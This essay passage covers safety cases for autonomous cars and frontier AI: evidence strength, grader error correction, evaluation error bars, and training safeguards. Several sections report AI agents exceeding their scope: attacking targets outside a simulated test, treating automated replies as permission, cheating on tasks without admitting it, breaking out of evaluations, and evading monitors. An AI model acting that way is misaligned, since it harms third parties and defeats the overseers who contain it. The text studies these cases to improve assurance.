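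Assurance 2.0 allows probabilities, but its users estimate how much confidence an argument deserves only after establishing that it is logically sound. In the example with ten hazards, they would stop at the one without evidence, before calculating anything. This avoids one source of misleading results, but the final figure still depends on judgement.

### Evidence that could have come out differently

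People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to give it too much weight. Safety cases encourage this confirmation bias because their writers set out to show that a system is safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The Nimrod had no learned components, so a manufacturer cannot expect to avoid this kind of failure by improving its machine-learning model.

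Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The comparison is

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a detector that meets its target passes a test 95% of the time, and one that does not passes 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely if the detector meets its target, so it is strong evidence that the detector does. If the test labels repeat the mistakes in the training labels, a bad detector might pass 90% of the time. The ratio is then only about 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence. An engineer who asks only whether the result fits the claim would give both passes the same weight.

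A search for defeaters works against the bias because it gives people the task of finding fault. Waymo also records counter-arguments in its safety case, so that a reviewer can see which objections the company considered and how it answered them. The record's usefulness depends on who raises the objections. Before the school-bus update of August 2025, the important objection would have been that other parts of the software used the predictions Waymo was about to change. Developers who know the system well are best placed to notice such a connection, but they also have the most reason to believe their work is safe, so manufacturers need outside reviewers too.

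Nobody can list every defeater, for the same reasons nobody can list everything that might matter on a street. An empty list of open defeaters may mean the argument is good or that the reviewers did not look hard. A reviewer can partly tell which by checking how many defeaters were raised, who raised them, and how many led to changes in the system.

### Revising the argument after launch

Burton and Herd describe two cycles. Before launch, engineers collect data, train, test and analyse the failures until the evidence supports the claim that the system meets its requirements. If it never does, they have to renegotiate the requirements, for example by giving the car a second sensor so that the detector is allowed to miss more. After launch, observations from the road start the process again. If the observations confirm the assumptions, the manufacturer may be able to relax restrictions such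 as a ban on driving at night, but only after repeating the analysis for the wider domain. If they contradict an assumption, the manufacturer has to restrict the system or take it out of service until it has a new safety argument.

Accident counts alone give a slow warning. Suppose a manufacturer claims at most 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, and its fleet drives 10 million miles a month. It should then expect no more than 0.3 such crashes a month, and might decide to suspend the service after three in one month. At the claimed rate, this would happen by chance in about 0.4% of months. But if the true rate were three times as high, three or more crashes would occur in only about 6% of months, and the fleet would drive for well over a year on average before the rule led to a suspension. Adding up crashes over several months would help, but the warning would still come only after people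 had been hurt.

Engineers can usually check assumptions sooner. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for manufacturers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may be false. For a pedestrian detector, these could include the share of road users it cannot classify, how often lidar finds a solid object that the camera missed, and how often a tracked person vanishes from a clear view. These events happen far more often than crashes. If cars in a university town record far more people pushing bicycles than the safety case assumes, engineers know that the claimed miss rate is no longer supported, even if nobody has been hurt.

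The manufacturer should write down before launch which observations will lead it to restrict or suspend the service, because once the cars are earning money it has strong reasons to explain away bad results. If an assumption fails only in certain places, the manufacturer can restrict the service there, for example by keeping the cars out of a university town. It should suspend the whole service if it cannot tell where an assumption fails, if a fallback that other claims rely on does not work, or if the failure rate exceeds the acceptance criterion. After a software update, it should also stop relying on claims that depend on the changed part until engineers have rechecked the evidence.

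A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how a fallback can fail. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car carried out its standard response of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misleading information from the company, and Cruise soon halted its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their response to collisions. The cars' design had treated pulling over as a safe response to such a crash, so every claim that relied on this fallback needed a new argument, including claims about future crashes.

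## When the output is text or a sequence of actions

A pedestrian detector returns boxes, which engineers can compare with labels. A language model returns text, and an agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns a sequence of actions. A safety case for either has the same parts as one for a car, but engineers find it harder to define, recognise and count failures.

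### Many acceptable replies

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so developers cannot list the answers in advance as they do for a detector's classes. One question can also have many acceptable answers. A model asked for the usual dose of a drug might write "10 mg", "ten milligrams" or a paragraph that includes the figure. The model splits its probability between these wordings, so each can have a low probability even if the model would almost never give a different dose.

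In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a way to measure uncertainty about the meaning instead of the wording. Software samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same, and calculates

semantic entropy = −(sum over meanings of share × ln(share))

If seven of ten answers mean 10 mg, two mean 100 mg and one means 1 mg, the semantic entropy is about 0.80. If all ten mean 10 mg, it is zero. A high value suggests that the model is guessing, but a low value is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong dose every time, just as several networks in an ensemble can make the same mistake.

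### Harm that depends on who asks

The question "How do I open this lock without the key?" may come from a tenant or from a burglar. Both send the same text, so the model has nothing in the input to tell them apart, and no reply can help only the tenant. In the safety contract, the guarantee G now depends on a circumstance c that the model does not receive:

for every input i and circumstance c: A(i, c) ⇒ G(i, c, M(i))

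Developers therefore have to choose one policy for everyone who sends that text. The choice resembles the braking threshold. If p is the share of askers who would use the answer to do harm, refusing is better when

p > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_harm)

where C_refusal is the cost of refusing an honest user and C_harm is the cost of helping a dishonest one. If helping a burglar is 999 times as bad as turning away a tenant, the model should refuse once more than one asker in 1,000 is a burglar. Developers can seldom measure p, and it differs between a public chatbot and a training tool for locksmiths. A claim that a model's replies are safe therefore needs a statement of who will use it.

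### Errors over a long task

If an agent takes each step correctly 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without an error about 61% of the time, and a 400-step task about 13% of the time. If it notices and repairs 90% of its errors, it will finish the 400-step task with no unrepaired errors about 82% of the time. Real agents can do better or worse, because one early misunderstanding can spoil every later step, and some errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, are hard to reverse.

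Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each harmless alone. An office agent may be allowed to open the customer list and to send files to a supplier, but not to send the customer list to the supplier. A test that checks each step separately would pass both. Engineers therefore have to examine whole runs, which may include hundreds of actions.

The safety case should state whether a failure rate is per step, per task or per user, just as a detector's failure rate should be identified as per frame or per encounter. Even at a rate of one harmful action per 10,000 tasks, a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce about 100 harmful actions a day.

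### Human and model graders

Developers often ask people to judge outputs against written criteria. People are slow and sometimes disagree, so developers increasingly use another language model to grade outputs against the criteria. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model graders tended to favour longer answers and that the order of the answers could change the grader's choice.

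Agreement of this kind may be enough to rank chatbots, but it is too low for measuring a failure rate of 1%. Engineers need to know how often the grader makes each kind of error. For a grader that looks for harmful replies, sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The share it flags overall is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

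Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and flags 2% of replies as harmful. The true rate of harmful replies is 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 replies, about 127 are harmful, and the grader flags 101 of them. It also flags 99 harmless ones, so almost half of the 200 flags are mistakes.

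When harmful replies are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True rate if the grader flags 2% and has 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0% |

Engineers measure specificity by having people check a sample of replies. If the grader wrongly flags 5 of 500 harmless replies, the estimated specificity is 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 97.7% to 99.7%. The true rate of harmful replies could then be from zero to about 2.1%, even before allowing for other uncertainty. With 100 wrong flags in 10,000 harmless replies, the range for the harmful-reply rate narrows to 1.0% to 1.5%.

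People can instead review every flag. In the example, they would confirm 101 of the 200 flags. Dividing 101 by the sensitivity of 80% gives the same estimate of about 127 harmful replies, without relying on specificity. Reviewers still need to know how many harmful replies the grader missed. About 25 of the 9,800 unflagged replies are harmful, so a random sample of 400 would contain only about one. Methods for estimating rare outputs don't remove this problem, because they also need a grader that can recognise those outputs.

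Both of the grader's error rates can change when the model it grades changes. A grader that catches 80% of one model's harmful replies may catch only 50% of another's if those replies are less obviously harmful. Engineers therefore have to recheck the grader on each new model's outputs.

Automatic scoring of agents can also fail because a program that checks only the final result may not detect how the agent reached it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls it cheating when a model pursues a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested for this attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. A pass obtained by cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. This can err on the side of caution in an argument that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, but it is a serious error in an argument that an agent does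 its job properly.

### Error bars for evaluations

Even if every answer is graded correctly, a model's score is uncertain because it depends on which questions and runs were sampled. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic, explains how to calculate this uncertainty. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.5 points.

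Many test sets contain groups of related questions, for instance several about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. If each group has m questions and the correlation between results in a group is ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 200 passages, five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3. The interval widens from ±2.5 to ±4.3 points, and the 1,000 questions provide as much information as about 333 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for groups more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests.

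Repeated runs need similar care. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Suppose a model answers 300 questions and its chances of success on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error of its average score is 2.9 percentage points with one run per question, 2.0 with four, and 1.7 with an unlimited number. More runs cannot reduce it below 1.7 because they provide no information about questions outside the set. An engineer who treated four runs as 1,200 independent results would report 1.4 points, which is too small.

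Engineers can often compare two versions of a model more precisely than they can measure either one, because difficult questions tend to be difficult for both. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 if the results are uncorrelated, but only 2.0 if their correlation is 0.5. To get this benefit, engineers have to analyse the difference question by question.

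These formulas work poorly for small tests. In 2025 Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova warned against relying on them with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommended alternatives such as Bayesian intervals. An agent that passes all 20 of its tests has a standard error of zero under the simple formula, although its true failure rate could be 14%.

AISI has published several tools for such problems. HiBayES uses a Bayesian model with a layer for each level of grouping, and optstop keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. AISI has also published a method for assessing model graders while answering the main research question. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the correction for grader errors with a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the grader. Leaving out that uncertainty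 can make the interval far too narrow, as the example with 500 checked replies showed.

### An agent outside its scope

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports an evaluation of an OpenAI model before its public release. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity test and measured whether it would also attack targets outside the test. Language models simulated the whole environment, so the model's actions did not affect real systems. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

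GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others depend on) in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

The instruction to complete a test leaves "and do nothing else" unstated. Computer scientists identified the same gap in software specifications. A person hired to test one company's security would normally understand that other companies were off limits. AISI then repeated the test with instructions that limited the model to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that the model still occasionally completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet. In ISO 21448 terms, the original result could be partly a specification insufficiency, but the later attacks are a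 performance insufficiency because the instructions excluded those targets.

Astra often sent requests for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never sent such requests. Astra's behaviour and the wrong answer from Waymo's remote worker in Austin both show that asking for permission is a useful safeguard only if whoever answers understands the request and is prepared to refuse.

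The percentages alone do not show how precise they are. Suppose there were 48 runs of each model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, so Astra's rate would clearly be higher. But if each model's 48 runs consisted of six runs in each of eight scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, they would provide only about as much information as 14 independent runs, which would be too few to establish a difference.

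The 29.2% is also a rate for AISI's scenarios without OpenAI's classifiers, not the share of ordinary tasks in which Astra attacks somebody. AISI gives awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, since models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, which makes the results weaker evidence of behaviour in real use. Still, AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt such actions outside a simulation.

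OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This and AISI's apparently conflicting result can both be true. OpenAI's alignment evaluations include a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, while AISI tested agents on cybersecurity work. An agent can improve on average but get worse on one kind of task, just as a detector can improve overall but miss more wheelchair users. A safety case for an agent that does security work therefore needs evidence from that kind of work.

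### Arguing that a model is incapable of harm

Researchers have been adapting safety cases to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models, since about 2024. Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that their developers should explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In the same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four types of argument that they could use:

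- Inability: the model cannot cause the harm, even if someone asks it to.
- Control: safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model attempted it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but would not.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system to be safe.

Inability is the simplest of these arguments. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for it in 2024, using cyberattacks as the example. Under it, developers describe how someone might use the model to cause harm, choose test tasks that represent the difficult parts, and decide what tools and help the model gets. If the model does poorly on the tasks, they argue that it would add little to the danger.

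Every step can fail. The tasks may omit an easier route to the same harm, and the test may allow the model too little time. AISI found that agents' measured abilities changed when it raised the usual computing limits. A small number of runs also supports only a weak claim. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, its success rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. Even if the success rate is only 5%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

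The argument also fails once models are capable enough. According to Help Net Security, in July 2026 agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Developers can hardly argue that such models are incapable of a cyberattack, so they have to rely on safeguards or on the models' behaviour.

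Evidence about behaviour is harder to obtain. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given simulated work as research assistants at an AI company. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. An outside reviewer may therefore have better evidence about one company's model than about another's, whichever model is safer.

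### Confidence in such arguments

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby use, to the cyber inability argument. They found it hard to quantify confidence in the top claim, but the attempt helped improve the argument. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

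A panel of language models produced the estimates, to make them easier to reproduce. The models followed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise. This makes the process more transparent, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be only weak evidence of accuracy. Like other calculated confidence figures, these estimates still need to be checked against later outcomes.

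### Whether the method transfers

Safety engineers disagree with some of this work because of what it leaves out. In 2025 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, where AMLAS originated, proposed the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It covers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity, combines social and technical evidence, and keeps established practices such as analysing risk in context. It concerns the whole system in use, so a model's test results are only part of the argument. For the question about the lock, developers following this approach would have to consider who uses the service and what else protects potential victims.

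*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier safety cases more directly. Researchers justify borrowing the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers borrow the name without the techniques. Their main example is timing. Many frontier safety cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no unacceptable behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want a frontier safety case to begin before training, cover choices such as which data to remove, and continue until the model is retired.

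This criticism is fair, but engineers know much more about how a thicker engine blade will behave when a bird hits it than developers know about how a change in training data will affect a model. Developers therefore still need tests to find out whether the change worked. For example, AISI found in its work on protein models that filtering the training data was an effective safeguard, but that the safeguard might not remain intact after further training. A safety case could cite the filtering as a design decision, but it would also need evidence about what users can do to the model afterwards.

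*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the differences between AI and traditional systems. Traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications, predictable components and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when it changes. The paper therefore offers templates for four recurring problems: discovering risks through tests, judging outputs when no correct answer is available, updating the case as the model changes, and deciding whether a risk exceeds a threshold.

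Where there is no correct answer, they suggest comparing the system with what it replaces. Their case study is a government system for evaluating companies' bids for public contracts. Officials may disagree about the best bid, but they can check whether the system makes no more serious mistakes than the existing process. This is the same idea as GAMAB, and it depends on the baseline in the same way. Perhaps nobody has certified the existing process or counted its mistakes. For a new kind of harm, there may be no existing process to compare with.

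The two papers differ less than their criticisms suggest. Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier AI needs some new techniques, and Lee and colleagues keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Both approaches also require more than a good test score. The method seems most likely to transfer to a narrow claim about one system, such as an agent that evaluates tenders and has no internet access. A claim that a general-purpose model is safe for every user and task is not limited in this way, even when it is written in better notation.

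### Safety cases for training

An agent can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face breach showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable.

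OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it in isolated computer environments, and monitoring its actions. They do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Any of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

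The writer of the dissenting report looks for defeaters but is an employee, so access for outside auditors also matters. A list of safeguards also needs to support a specific claim. Reviewers can examine "the chance that an agent reaches the internet unnoticed during this run is below 1 in 10,000" much more easily than "we have strong containment", even if they conclude that nobody can yet demonstrate the first claim.

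Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also cite Bowen and colleagues, who worry that developers could present one convincing case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers expect a case to change over a system's life and have long criticised cases that are filed away and not used. The Nimrod review partly supports the critics, since the Nimrod safety case was written within an established engineering tradition and still failed. That failure is a reason to require independent review and to avoid treating the document as a formality, but it does not show how collecting evidence without an explicit argument would avoid the same bias.

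In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on OpenAI's decision not to release its next model, Zvi Mowshowitz is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be far better than current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The company relies on several layers of protection and puts more weight on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave.

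Layers of protection provide less safety when their failures are correlated, as with a car's sensors. Suppose a model escapes from its isolated environment in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 100,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be better at avoiding detection. If the monitor misses half of that model's escapes, the rate rises to one run in 2,000. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring may both become less reliable as models improve, so greater capability could be a common cause of failure. Engineers need to test the layers together against the most capable model they intend to train, and repeat the tests when the model improves.
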